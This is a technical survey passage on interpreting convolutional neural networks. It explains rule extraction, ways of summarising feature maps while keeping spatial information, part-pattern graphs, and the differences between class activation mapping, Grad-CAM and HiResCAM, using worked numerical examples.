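*A Two-Step Rule-Extraction Technique for a CNN* (Bologna and Fossati, 2020) avoids the analyst's pooling. Its rule conditions are thresholds on individual neurons, and a neuron in a convolutional layer is one filter's output at one position. In the running example, "top left is at least 4" is true for images 1 and 3, and "bottom right is at least 4" is true only for image 3. Together the two conditions separate all three images, which ERIC's single bit can't do.

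Bologna and Fossati's first network classifies handwritten digits from MNIST. After its own max-pooling layers, it has 32 filters on a 4 by 4 grid, or 512 neurons, which feed two fully connected layers. To find usable thresholds, they pass each neuron's value through a staircase function with 50 or 100 steps. With 100 steps, the network's accuracy fell only from 99.39% to 99.36%. Rounding activations therefore need not reduce accuracy much if the steps are fine enough and the later layers stay in place. ERIC, by contrast, allows only two levels and replaces those layers.

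The rules extracted from this version matched its predictions on 98.27% of test images and were 97.82% accurate. But there were 1,570 rules, averaging 11.6 conditions each, or about 18,000 conditions in total. Bologna and Fossati describe the interactions between filters as very complex.

These conditions still refer to neurons, whose meaning isn't obvious, so a second step translates each rule into conditions on pixels. The rule that covered the most training images, 2,479 pictures of the digit 1, became 157 pixel rules. Three others, chosen at random, became 124, 204 and 218. Bologna and Fossati also applied the first step to VGG, using 512 outputs per image, but skipped the second because it would have taken too long without a GPU version of their software.

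The difference from ERIC's 25 rules probably has other causes besides position. MNIST has ten classes instead of three, and its rules use many possible thresholds per neuron and approximate the network very closely. The rules are also unordered, so each one has to include all its conditions. In an ordered list like NeSyFOLD's, a rule applies only if the earlier ones have failed, which leaves many conditions implicit.

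Still, some of the growth is unavoidable when every position has its own condition. Suppose a filter detects wheels, and a wheel can appear anywhere on a 7 by 7 grid. Expressing "there is a wheel" takes one condition if the filter is pooled, but 49 rules if each position is treated separately. Expressing "there is a wheel somewhere and a face somewhere" then takes 49 × 49 = 2,401 rules. Handwritten digits are an easier case because they are centred in the image.

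In return, these rules can reveal a dependence on location that pooled ones would hide. Bologna and Fossati also extracted rules from a network that classifies skin lesions as benign or malignant. One rule for "benign" requires certain pixels in the top left corner to be fairly dark. They checked the training images and found that benign ones had a dark corner more often, possibly because of how the photographs were taken. A condition on a pooled "dark area" filter could not have distinguished the corner from the lesion.

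Other researchers look for conditions at a scale between a single neuron and a whole map. *Rule extraction from binary neural networks with convolutional rules for model validation* proposes rules whose complexity depends on filter size, not image size. Boutay, Leblanc, Bologna and colleagues combine pixel values with probabilities for image patches, so that a condition can refer to a region.

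## Keeping several values per filter

A few numbers per filter are often enough to record roughly where the filter responded, so an analyst can keep track of position without a separate rule for every cell of the grid. The table gives the size of several such representations for a layer with 512 filters on a 14 by 14 grid, like the last convolutional layers of VGG16.

| Representation | Values per filter | Values per image |
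|---|---|---|
| Full map | 196 | 100,352 |
| Pyramid of 1, 4 and 16 regions | 21 | 10,752 |
| Three peaks with height, row and column | 9 | 4,608 |
| 3 by 3 block of low frequencies | 9 | 4,608 |
| 2 by 2 grid | 4 | 2,048 |
| Total, centroid and spread | 4 | 2,048 |
| Mean, maximum or one learned weighting | 1 | 512 |

Even the pyramid takes only about 2 gigabytes for 50,000 images, so storage is rarely a reason to choose one smaller option over another. It matters more which differences between images each option keeps and how it fails.

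### Fixed regions

The simplest option is to divide the grid into regions $R_1, \dots, R_G$ and average each region separately:

$$g_{c,r} = \frac{1}{|R_r|}\sum_{(i,j)\in R_r} A_c(i,j).$$

With a 2 by 2 grid of regions, the three maps in the running example become

$$
\begin{pmatrix} 2&0\\0&0 \end{pmatrix},\quad
\begin{pmatrix} 1&0\\1&0 \end{pmatrix},\quad
\begin{pmatrix} 2&0\\0&2 \end{pmatrix}.
$$

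All three are now different. The regions are equal in size, so averaging the four values gives back the overall mean. Taking the maximum in each region instead would preserve the height of the peaks.

Within each region, pooling still loses the same kinds of information as pooling over the whole image. Four 2s in the top left quarter give the same result as the single 8 in image 1. Two filters that are active in the same region may also be responding to different objects, so a red square and a striped circle in one quarter of the image still look like a red striped triangle.

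A fixed grid also treats small movements inconsistently. Moving the 8 in image 1 from the first row and column to the second doesn't change the summary. Moving it one more column to the right takes it across a boundary, so the 2 in the summary moves to another entry. This changes the summary by a Euclidean distance of $\sqrt{4+4} \approx 2.8$, while deleting the 8 would change it by only 2. So the problem that led analysts to pool returns at the boundaries.

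A *spatial pyramid* reduces this problem by keeping several grids at once, for example the whole map, a 2 by 2 grid and a 4 by 4 grid. If the regions divide evenly, each coarse average can be computed from the finer ones, so the 21 values contain no more information than the finest 16. The coarse levels still help when comparing images, because a peak that crosses a boundary in the fine grid often stays in the same coarse region. The whole-map value also lets a decision tree test with one condition whether a filter responds anywhere in the image.

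Feature maps often don't divide evenly into regions. Rahimzadeh and colleagues, for instance, average 2 by 2 windows to turn a 7 by 7 map into a 3 by 3 one. Unless the software pads the map, those windows cover only six rows and six columns, leaving out 13 of the 49 positions. Other software makes the regions overlap. An object at the edge could disappear from the summary, so it is worth checking how the software handles uneven grids.

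### Low-frequency coefficients

Since the mean keeps only the zero frequency of a map's Fourier transform, another way to keep more detail is to add the next few frequencies. With rows $r$ and columns $s$ counted from 0, the coefficients are

$$F(u,v) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{HW}}\sum_{r=0}^{H-1}\sum_{s=0}^{W-1} m(r,s)\, e^{-2\pi \mathrm{i}\,(ur/H + vs/W)}.$$

Here $u$ counts the waves from top to bottom and $v$ the waves from left to right. The lowest coefficients for the running example are:

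| Image | $F(0,0)$ | $F(0,1)$ | $F(1,0)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | $1-\mathrm{i}$ | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | $2+2\mathrm{i}$ | $2+2\mathrm{i}$ |

Image 2 does not vary from top to bottom, so its $F(1,0)$ is zero. In spectral pooling, Rippel and colleagues keep a central block of low frequencies, of any size, and transform it back into a smaller map. A 3 by 3 block takes nine real numbers to store, because the coefficients of opposite frequencies are complex conjugates.

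The squared error from cropping equals the sum of the squared coefficients that the crop removes. For image 2, the nine lowest frequencies contain all of the nonzero coefficients, so the map can be recovered exactly. For image 1, they contain only 36/64, or 56%, of the sum of squares. Rebuilding that map from them turns the 8 into 4.5 and produces values of −1.5 two cells away, where the filter did not respond. Keeping only low frequencies therefore works well for broad responses but blurs the isolated peaks that many late-layer filters produce.

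Rippel and colleagues found that spectral pooling reconstructs ImageNet photographs with less squared error than max-pooling when both keep the same number of values. However, photographs are smoother than many feature maps, and max-pooling isn't designed to minimise squared error. Rippel and colleagues also note the drawback that every Fourier coefficient depends on the whole map. This matters for explanations because no coefficient refers to a particular place. They suggest wavelets, which are waves confined to a region, as a compromise.

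The magnitudes of the coefficients don't change when the whole pattern shifts, but keeping only the magnitudes can make different patterns indistinguishable. The transform treats opposite edges of the map as neighbours, so image 3, with 8s in opposite corners, has the same magnitudes as a map in which two 8s touch diagonally.

### The highest peaks, with their coordinates

For filters with isolated responses, an analyst can store the $N$ highest positions directly:

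$$P_N(m) = \big\{(m(i_k,j_k),\; i_k,\; j_k)\big\}_{k=1}^{N}, \qquad m(i_1,j_1)\ge m(i_2,j_2)\ge\dots$$

Image 1 gives (8, 1, 1), and image 3 gives (8, 1, 1) and (8, 4, 4). A crop around a single maximum would miss the second location in image 3. The top-$N$ pooling of Alameda-Pineda and colleagues selects the same positions, then averages their values. To show which parts of an image matter for their prediction, they also build a map that keeps the values at those positions and sets the rest to zero. The coordinates are therefore available in their network, although the pooled output omits them.

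Storing up to $N$ peaks per filter preserves each peak's height and exact grid position, as well as the number of detections up to $N$. It also shows whether the peaks of two filters coincide, but not how large an area each response covers. In image 2, eight positions are tied, so the choice of three peaks is arbitrary.

In real feature maps, the three positions with the highest activations are often neighbours within one response. The usual remedy is to take the highest position, exclude everything within a set distance of it, and repeat. Choosing the distance takes judgement, because too small a distance counts one object twice and too large a distance merges two objects.

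The order of the peaks is also unstable. If the bottom right peak in image 3 rises from 8 to 8.1, the first peak's row changes from 1 to 4, although the map has barely changed. This makes "row of peak 1" an unreliable input for a classifier. It is safer to treat the peaks as an unordered set and check, for example, whether any peak falls in a given region.

### Total activation, centroid and spread

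A different way around the ordering problem is to describe the response as a whole. *Sparse Imagination for Efficient Visual World Model Planning* did this with simulated particles. Instead of predicting 12,774 separate locations, which have no natural order, *Sparse Imagination for Efficient Visual World Model Planning* (2025) predicts the mean and standard deviation of their coordinates. For a non-negative feature map, the activations act as weights:

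$$S = \sum_{i,j} m(i,j), \qquad (\bar\imath,\bar\jmath) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{i,j} m(i,j)\,(i,j),$$

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{i,j} m(i,j)\big[(i-\bar\imath)^2 + (j-\bar\jmath)^2\big].$$

| Image | Total $S$ | Centroid (row, column) | Spread $\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | (1, 1) | 0 |
| 2 | 8 | (2.5, 1.5) | 1.22 |
| 3 | 16 | (2.5, 2.5) | 2.12 |

This describes images 1 and 2 well. For image 3, it puts the centroid in the middle of the map, where the filter is inactive. The large spread suggests that the centroid may be misleading, but it doesn't distinguish two peaks from one wide response. Two 8s in the other pair of corners would also give the same four numbers, and only the covariance between row and column would distinguish the two diagonals.

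Weak background activity causes a more common error. Suppose a 14 by 14 map has an 8 in the top left corner and 0.1 everywhere else. The background adds up to 19.5, more than twice the peak, and pulls the centroid to row 5.6 and column 5.6. Setting small activations to zero first prevents this. Negative activations can put the centroid outside the grid, so the method needs values from after the ReLU. The centroid is also undefined when every activation is zero.

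### Learned spatial weightings

All the summaries so far use a fixed recipe. If the analyst has something to predict, such as a concept label, training can decide which positions count:

$$s_c = \sum_{i,j} w_c(i,j)\,A_c(i,j).$$

The mean is the case where every weight is $1/HW$. With weights of 1 in the top left corner, 2 in the bottom right and 0 elsewhere, the running example gives 8, 1 and 24, so even a single number can separate the three images if the weights suit the task. That number keeps only the information that helped predict the training labels.

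Wise-SrNet learns such weights for each filter of a classifier, and Rahimzadeh and colleagues report that this led to overfitting. They reduced it by forbidding negative weights and by averaging each map down to 3 by 3 before applying the weights. The averaging cut the extra parameters for ResNet-50 from 102,400 to 20,480. Overfitting is a far greater risk for an analyst with 70 examples of a concept than for a network with a full training set.

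Neuroscientists face the same shortage of data when they predict how cells in the visual system respond to images. Klindt, Ecker and colleagues (2017), in *Neural system identification for large populations separating "what" and "where"*, reduce the number of weights by splitting them into two factors. For each recorded cell $n$, a mask $M_n$ gives the positions that matter and a vector $v_n$ gives the filters that matter:

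$$\hat r_n = \sum_{i,j,c} A_c(i,j)\;M_n(i,j)\;v_{n,c}.$$

For a 14 by 14 by 512 layer, this takes 196 + 512 = 708 weights instead of 100,352. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights pushes most of them to zero, so the result can often be read as "this filter, in this place". But all the filters share one mask, so a pattern such as "red on the left and stripes on the right" needs two masks.

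Klindt and colleagues tested the model on simulated cells whose true locations they knew. With 256 samples and 1,000 cells, it learned much cleaner filters than ordinary regression did with 4,096 samples, but it explained 55% of the explainable variance in responses, against 65% for regression. Supplying the correct filter and fitting only the masks barely improved performance, so the bottleneck was learning the cells' locations.

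In a harder simulation, each cell copied one unit of VGG-19, a 19-layer network. The factorised model beat one with a separate weight for every filter and position, especially when data were scarce. However, each simulated cell was built with one filter and one location, as the factorised model assumes. The model also outperformed earlier models on recordings from mouse visual cortex, which is stronger evidence for the design.

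A learned mask stays in the same place for every image, so it suits a cell that watches one part of the visual field. It doesn't suit a dog that may be anywhere in a photograph. *Attentive probes* solve this by calculating the weights from the image itself. Write $x_p$ for the position vector at position $p$ and $q$ for a learned *query* vector. Then

$$a_p = \frac{e^{q\cdot x_p}}{\sum_{p'} e^{q\cdot x_{p'}}}, \qquad y = \sum_p a_p\,x_p.$$

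Positions that match the query get most of the weight, wherever they are. The mean was the same for the earlier images of a red striped triangle (A) and of a red square with a striped circle (B), but $y$ differs. With $q = (1, 1)$, the triangle's position vector (8, 8) gets nearly all the weight in image A, so $y$ is about (8, 8). In image B, the square and the circle share the weight, so $y$ is about (4, 4). A readout of this general kind also recovered the pairing of colour and shape in the cluttered synthetic scenes described earlier.

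Attention weights always sum to 1, so two identical triangles give the same $y$ as one. With a single filter and a query of 1, the running example gives about 8.0, 0.7 and 8.0, which is almost the same as the maximum. $y$ also contains no coordinates unless the position vectors do. An analyst who wants to know where the concept was has to keep the weights $a_p$ as well.

*Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (2025) compares many versions of this readout and proposes a cheaper one with several queries. Each query has its own attention map and fills its own part of the output:

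$$y_k = W_k\sum_p a_{k,p}\,x_p.$$

With 512 channels and eight queries, computing the attention takes 4,096 weights, compared with 262,656 in a standard design that first projects every position vector. Neither count includes the matrices $W_k$, which both designs also need. In the paper's experiments, the probe beat average pooling and earlier attentive probes on a range of image classifiers, and queries with sharper attention on the object contributed more to accuracy. *SpaRRTa* (2026), a benchmark for spatial relations between objects, uses average pooling, a single attention map and the multi-query version as alternative readouts.

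More flexible readouts don't always do better. *Video Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures for Facial Expression Recognition* (2026) uses an attentive probe partly because earlier work on V-JEPA, a video model, reported a 17% gain on action videos. *Can Visual World Models See Force?* (2026) found a smaller gain for V-JEPA on the task it tested, from a correlation of 0.37 to 0.44, but the correlation fell for two other models. The comparison may be unfair to those two models because the probe had about 4.3 million trainable parameters and its settings were chosen on V-JEPA.

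A more accurate readout may also be worse for other purposes. In *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026), probes on averaged activations detected combinations of colour and shape with 73% to 89% accuracy, less than attentive probes. But adding their learned directions to a model's activations changed its answers more reliably than adding directions from unregularised attentive probes. All this recent work concerns transformers, and convolutional position vectors may behave differently.

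### Splitting one filter into several part patterns

The methods above describe where a filter responded but not whether its responses mean the same thing, so a filter that responds to both dog faces and car wheels is a problem for all of them. *Interpreting CNN Knowledge via an Explanatory Graph* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2017) addresses this by splitting each filter into several *part patterns*. Each pattern is a node in a graph, and each edge links it to a pattern in the next higher layer that tends to appear at a steady distance from it. *Explanatory Graphs for CNNs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2018) describes the method more fully.

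The idea is that a real part of an object has neighbours. If a peak comes from a horse's ear, other filters should respond to the head at roughly the same offset in every image. A peak from background clutter has no such companion. The learning works from the top layer down:

1. Crop the photographs to one kind of animal and fine-tune the network to separate it from other images.
2. Give each filter a fixed number of candidate patterns. For VGG-16, this is 40 in the two lower of the four chosen layers and 20 in the two upper ones.
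3. In the top layer, give each pattern a usual position within the crop.
4. In each lower layer, connect every pattern to 15 patterns in the layer above, and use their positions in the current image to predict where it should be.
5. Assign each activation to the patterns that best predict its position, or to a "none" category for noise.
6. Update the usual positions and the connections, and repeat steps 4 to 6 for 20 rounds.

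If pattern $V'$ lies at $p_{V'}$ in the current image, the predicted position of pattern $V$ is

$$\mu_{V'\to V} = p_{V'} + (\mu_V - \mu_{V'}),$$

where $\mu_V$ and $\mu_{V'}$ are the usual positions. Suppose an ear usually lies 10 pixels above and 20 pixels to the left of the head pattern. If the head moves, the predicted position of the ear moves with it. A Gaussian around the prediction allows for some variation, and the model combines the predictions from all 15 connections. On a new image, the pattern goes to the position with the highest product of activation and probability. A weak peak in the right place can therefore beat a strong one in the wrong place, which no ranking by height would allow.

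Zhang and colleagues measured whether a pattern follows the same body part by its *location instability*. They calculated the distance from the pattern's inferred position to a labelled landmark, such as the head, and divided it by the image's diagonal. The standard deviation of this distance over many images, averaged over the head, back and tail, is the instability. On photographs of birds, the results were:

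| Network | Highest peak of a filter | Pattern in the graph |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.133 | 0.085 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.135 | 0.086 |
| VGG-16 | 0.140 | 0.064 |
| VAE-GAN encoder | 0.194 | 0.107 |

The improvement is large, but some of it may come from selection. The comparison was between the 500 highest-scoring patterns and the 500 most active filters. The four VGG-16 layers have 61,440 patterns but only 2,048 filters, so the patterns were selected much more strictly. The method also looks for stable spatial relations, which is close to what the metric measures.

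A second test used the patterns to find animals' heads, with only three labelled examples. An extra model chose the relevant patterns and combined their positions. The table gives the average distance from the correct position, along with the best result from the other methods. In the last column, the extra model is the same but the patterns come from a search that used part labels.

| Images | Graph | Best other method | Patterns found with part labels |
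|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 0.086 | 0.233 | 0.092 |
| Six kinds of animal | 0.177 | 0.244 | 0.177 |
| 30 kinds of animal | 0.125 | 0.184 | 0.134 |

The graph needs no labels, yet the patterns it produces are at least as useful as those found with labels. In the last column, both kinds of pattern benefit from the extra model, which suggests that much of the lead over the other methods comes from that model.

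Zhang and colleagues chose the number of patterns per filter in the graph, and they don't claim that a VGG-16 filter really detects 20 or 40 things. The graph mostly treats textures as noise because they have no fixed place on the object. It also describes a network fine-tuned on crops of one animal, so it's unclear how well it would describe the same filters on ordinary, crowded photographs.

### Training each filter to respond in one place

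Instead of describing a filter's several responses, Zhang, Wu and Zhu, in *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks*, train the network so that each late-layer filter has only one. They don't use part labels. For an $n$ by $n$ map, they define a template for each possible peak position $\mu$:

$$T_\mu(i,j) = \tau\,\max\!\Big(1 - \beta\,\frac{\lVert (i,j)-\mu\rVert_1}{n},\; -1\Big), \qquad \beta = 4,\quad \tau = \frac{0.5}{n^2}.$$

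The template is highest at $\mu$ and falls with distance from it, eventually below zero. During a forward pass, the network finds the position of the map's largest activation, multiplies the map by the template centered there and sets negative results to zero. On a 14 by 14 map, at most 25 positions around the peak can remain nonzero.

A loss term also trains the filter to produce maps that fit the templates. The fit is the sum of the cell-by-cell products of map and template. On a 4 by 4 grid, the template is $\tau$ at the peak, 0 at the adjacent cells and $-\tau$ everywhere else. The fit is $8\tau$ for image 1, $-4\tau$ for image 2 if the top left corner is taken as the peak, and 0 for image 3, because the second peak cancels the first. So training favours maps like image 1. Each filter also belongs to one class. For images of other classes, the target template is negative everywhere, so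 the loss trains the filter to stay inactive on them.

The peak may be in a different place in each image, because only repeated responses within one image count against the filter. Zhang and colleagues assume that repeated shapes are usually textures, and that even a left and a right eye can have separate filters because their surroundings differ.

They compared ordinary and interpretable versions of four networks. *Part match* is the probability that a filter's active region overlaps its best-matching body part with an IoU above 0.2. With a separate network for each of six kinds of animal, the averages were:

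| Network | Part match | Location instability | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.348 → 0.654 | 0.140 → 0.088 | 95.40 → 93.93 |
| VGG-M | 0.357 → 0.708 | 0.141 → 0.088 | 96.82 → 94.17 |
| VGG-S | 0.257 → 0.390 | 0.139 → 0.089 | 97.74 → 95.47 |
| VGG-16 | 0.495 → 0.770 | 0.139 → 0.096 | 98.66 → 95.39 |

The mask directly improves part match, because removing distant activations leaves a compact region that is more likely to fit a compact part. The drop in instability is better evidence that the filters themselves changed, because instability depends only on the position of the highest activation.

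Accuracy fell by 1.5 to 3.3 percentage points in these tests. When one network had to distinguish all six animals, the interpretable versions were more accurate. VGG-M's accuracy, for example, rose from 81.93% to 88.03% under one of the two loss functions. The interpretable versions also had an extra convolutional layer, which could explain part of the gain.

For a filter trained this way, a maximum and its coordinates describe the map almost completely, so the one-number summary loses much less. But, as with sparsity training, the explanation then describes the new network, not the original, so the graph is more relevant for a model already in use. Visualisations also showed that the new filters covered only part of the object, mostly animals' heads. Zhang and colleagues left out residual networks because skip connections tend to mix the patterns of different filters in one map.

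### The same cell can show different parts

Any representation that stores positions must define them relative to something. If they are relative to the image frame, the cell in row 4, column 4 may show a dog's ear in one photograph and sky in the next. Comparing the two cells then compares unrelated things, even if their values were fully preserved.

Suppose filter 12 detects ears and filter 40 detects noses, and both have one clear peak on a 14 by 14 grid. In photograph 1, the dog fills a box 8 cells wide and high that starts at (2, 2). In photograph 2, the dog is half as large and its box starts at (8, 6). The peaks could be described in three ways:

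| Coordinates | Photograph 1 | Photograph 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | Ear (4, 4), nose (8, 6) | Ear (9, 7), nose (11, 8) |
| Object-relative | Ear (0.25, 0.25), nose (0.75, 0.5) | Ear (0.25, 0.25), nose (0.75, 0.5) |
| Filter-relative, nose minus ear | (4, 2) | (2, 1) |

*Absolute coordinates* need no extra information, but they change whenever the object moves within the image. They work for images with a standard layout, such as centred digits or aligned scans. They are also the right choice for questions about the frame itself, such as whether a filter misses objects near the border or a skin-lesion classifier relies on a dark corner.

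*Object-relative coordinates* are measured from the corner of the object's box and divided by the box's size. This removes location and scale, so the two photographs agree exactly. The method requires a box from a person or a detector, and any error in the box moves all the coordinates. It also assumes a similar pose, since a dog lying on its back has its ears at the bottom of the box.

*Filter-relative coordinates* give the position of one filter's peak relative to another's. They don't require a box, and they don't change when the dog moves without changing size. Here the dog shrank, so the distance between the peaks halved, but the direction stayed the same. The explanatory graph uses such offsets below its top layer, so its Gaussians must be wide enough to cover changes in scale. Cropping the images to the animal first reduces this variation and makes top-layer positions roughly object-relative.

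Reflections change some spatial relations but not others. If photograph 1 is flipped, the offset changes from (4, 2) to (4, −2), so the ear is still above the nose but is now to the right of it. To compare filters from different layers, whose grids differ, Zhang and colleagues convert every position to image pixels, using the centre of its receptive field, before they measure offsets.

An analyst with some labelled landmarks can use location instability to check whether a filter's peak means the same thing across images. A low value suggests that it does. The measure uses distance but not direction, so a peak that appeared at different points on a circle around the head would score perfectly on that landmark. Using several landmarks, as Zhang and colleagues do, makes this unlikely. A fixed point in the middle of the crop would be a useful baseline, since landmarks don't move much in tightly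 cropped photographs and even a fixed point could score low.

### Writing rules about place

With a grid or a list of peaks, a rule can mention position and still be short. To express "filter 12 is active in the upper left", the analyst averages that region and applies a threshold:

$$g_{12,\text{upper left}}(x) > \theta_{12}.$$

In the running example, a 2 by 2 grid gives twelve regional values, four for each image. With their average, 0.67, as the threshold, the filter is active in the upper left of all three images, in the lower left of only image 2 and in the lower right of only image 3. The rule "upper left and not lower left and not lower right" therefore matches only image 1. A decision tree for 512 filters has 2,048 such conditions available, but each rule still uses only a few.

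The four regions should normally share one threshold, since the filter detects the same pattern everywhere. ERIC sets each filter's threshold by averaging over the training images. Doing this separately for each region could bring the threshold close to zero in a corner where the filter rarely responds, so that even a very faint activation there would count as "active".

A relation between two filters needs their peaks. Write $h_c$ and $i_c$ for the height and row of filter $c$'s highest peak, with rows numbered from the top. "Filter 12 is active above filter 40" becomes

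$$h_{12} > \theta_{12}\;\text{ and }\; h_{40} > \theta_{40}\;\text{ and }\; i_{40} - i_{12} \ge \delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the smallest difference in rows that counts, for example 1. The conditions on height are essential. Most software returns the first cell as the maximum of a blank map, so without them an inactive filter would appear to be at the top of every image. The rule is true for both photographs of the dog, while "filter 12 is active in the upper half" is true only for photograph 1.

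Replacing the last condition with a limit on the distance between the peaks gives "filter 12 is active close to filter 40". A limit of zero requires co-location, so "red and striped at the same position" is true for the striped triangle but not for the square and circle.

If each filter has several peaks, the analyst has to decide which ones to compare. Checking whether any peak of filter 12 lies above any peak of filter 40 can combine parts of two objects, such as one dog's ear and another dog's nose. Limiting the distance between the two peaks makes this less likely, but when dogs are close together, the nose nearest to an ear may still belong to another dog.

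The number of possible relations grows quickly with the number of filters. Among 512 filters there are 261,632 ordered pairs, each with its own "above" condition, and a tree that searches all of them will find some that fit the training images by chance. One way to limit the search is to extract pooled rules first and consider relations only between the filters in them. ERIC's rules about desert roads, forest roads and streets use 33 filters, which leaves 1,056 ordered pairs.

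## Showing where the evidence for a class lies

Grids, peaks and rules about position show where filters responded. Explaining why a network chose a class also requires knowing how each filter affects the class score, because a strong response can raise the score, lower it or leave it unchanged. *Class activation mapping* combines this information to calculate how much the activations at each position support one chosen class, and displays the results as a heatmap over the image.

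### Class activation mapping

The original method, CAM, dates from 2016 and works on networks that end in GAP and a linear head. It multiplies each feature map by the class's weight for that filter and adds up the results:

$$\mathrm{CAM}_k(i,j) = \sum_{c} w_{kc}\,A_c(i,j).$$

Suppose the filter in the running example has a weight of 0.5 for the class "bird", and all other filters have a weight of zero. The CAM for image 3 then has a 4 in two opposite corners and 0 elsewhere. Its mean is 0.5, which is what the filter adds to the score, and the map shows that this 0.5 comes from the two corners.

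Before displaying the map, software usually sets negative values to zero, rescales the rest to between 0 and 1, and enlarges the grid to the size of the image. Removing the negative values hides evidence against the class, and rescaling makes a class with almost no support look as bright as the top-scoring class. Enlarging a 7 by 7 grid turns 49 numbers into a smooth outline that looks much more precise than it is. The raw grid is therefore worth keeping along with the picture.

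### Grad-CAM and HiResCAM

CAM needs one weight per filter, and a network that flattens its last maps has one per filter and position instead. Grad-CAM, from 2017, gets around this with gradients. It calculates how much the class score would change per unit of activation at each position, then averages this over the map to get a single weight for the filter:

$$\alpha_{kc} = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial z_k}{\partial A_c(i,j)}, \qquad \mathrm{GradCAM}_k(i,j) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_c \alpha_{kc}\,A_c(i,j)\Big).$$

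So Grad-CAM keeps every position of the feature map but pools the gradient. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, argue that this pooling can make the map highlight places the network did not use. Their alternative multiplies the gradient and the activation at each position before adding up the filters:

$$\mathrm{HiResCAM}_k(i,j) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_c \frac{\partial z_k}{\partial A_c(i,j)}\,A_c(i,j)\Big).$$

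An example with one filter and two positions shows the difference. The activations are 4 and 2, and the class score is a weighted sum with weights 3 and −1. The gradient of a weighted sum is just its weights, and their average is 1. Before the ReLU, the two methods give:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Weight | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| HiResCAM | 12 | −2 | 10 |
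| Grad-CAM | 4 | 2 | 6 |

Position 2 lowers the score by 2, but Grad-CAM marks it as supporting the class, at half the strength of position 1. The HiResCAM values add up to the score of 10, while the Grad-CAM values add up to only 6. The missing 4 is the last term in the earlier formula for a flattened layer, which depends on how weights and activations vary together across positions. Averaging the gradient therefore loses the same part of the score as averaging the feature map.

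Other weights produce different errors. With weights of 3 and −3, the average is zero, so the filter disappears from the Grad-CAM map although it contributes 12 at one position and −6 at the other. With weights of 3 and 0, the average is 1.5 and Grad-CAM gives 6 and 3, although the filter contributes nothing at the second position.

The last of these errors also occurs in trained networks. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, trained a VGG-like network that could not use the lower part of the image, and found that most CAM-based methods can still give that part positive scores. HiResCAM avoids this error whenever the later layers do not use a position, because the gradient there is zero.

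### When the three methods agree

For a network with GAP and a linear head, the choice between these methods makes no difference. The class score depends on each map only through its mean, so its derivative with respect to one activation is

$$\frac{\partial z_k}{\partial A_c(i,j)} = \frac{w_{kc}}{HW}.$$

The right-hand side doesn't contain $i$ or $j$, so the gradient is the same at every position, and averaging it changes nothing. Before the ReLU, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM therefore both equal

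$$\frac{1}{HW}\sum_c w_{kc}\,A_c(i,j) = \frac{1}{HW}\,\mathrm{CAM}_k(i,j).$$

Rescaling the map to the range 0 to 1 removes the factor $1/HW$. The head's constant $b_k$ is already gone because it doesn't depend on the activations.

Grad-CAM and HiResCAM also agree if the head after GAP is nonlinear, because the head receives only the mean of each map, and every activation in a map affects that mean equally. Bhavikatti and Stamp (2026) unintentionally tested this in *A Comparison of Malware Image Transformations Using Grad-CAM and Hybrid Learning Models*. Their network turns malware files into images and classifies them using GAP followed by two dense layers. The two kinds of heatmap differed by 0.00000004 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. GAP fully explains this similarity, which Bhavikatti and Stamp attribute to the small 7 by 7 grid. A larger grid would have given the same result, and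 the tiny differences are probably rounding errors.

The result requires GAP. *Empowering CAM-Based Methods with Capability to Generate Fine-Grained and High-Faithfulness Explanations* (Qiu, Jin and Zhang, 2023) states that Grad-CAM is equivalent to CAM when a single fully connected layer follows the maps. But the two-position example meets that condition without GAP, and Grad-CAM gives a contribution the wrong sign.

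The maps must also come from the right place in the network. Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, points out that a normalisation layer and a ReLU usually sit between the last convolution and GAP. The methods agree on the maps that enter GAP but can disagree on the convolution's raw output, because the ReLU sets the gradient to zero at some positions and not at others. Two analysts who both report using "the last convolutional layer" of a ResNet-50 may therefore get different answers about whether the choice of method matters.

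### Where HiResCAM's guarantee ends

Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM shows exactly which positions raise the class score when a network has one fully connected layer after its last feature maps. They write the score as a sum of weights times activations, plus a constant, and HiResCAM displays the terms of that sum grouped by position. GAP with a linear head is a special case in which the weights are equal across positions.

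The guarantee doesn't cover earlier layers or networks with several fully connected layers, such as VGG-16, as Draelos and Carin acknowledge. A gradient describes the effect of a small change, and in a nonlinear network a large change can have a different effect. Suppose two positions have activations 4 and 2, and the rest of the network adds them, subtracts 5 and applies a ReLU, so the score is 1. Both gradients are 1, so HiResCAM gives the positions 4 and 2, which makes the first look twice as important as the second. But removing either activation lowers the score by the same amount, 1, because the ReLU stops it at zero.

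Even where the guarantee holds, it applies to grid positions rather than pixels, because each position can depend on a large part of the image. For sensitive uses, Draelos and Carin recommend either CAM on a network with GAP or HiResCAM on a network with one fully connected layer.

### Tests on photographs

Draelos and Carin compared Grad-CAM and HiResCAM on PASCAL VOC 2012, a collection of photographs with outlines for 20 kinds of object. Its validation set has 1,449 images. They used variants of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 in which a fully connected layer replaces GAP, because the two methods would otherwise have produced the same maps.

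They first measured the distance between each heatmap and the locations the network used. For Grad-CAM on the ResNet-34 variant, the average distance ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for aeroplanes. For HiResCAM, it was 0 for every class by definition, because the locations the network used were defined as the products of weight and activation, which make up the HiResCAM map. The comparison therefore measures how far Grad-CAM departs from HiResCAM in practice. It adds no evidence that HiResCAM is correct, since that claim rests on the proof.

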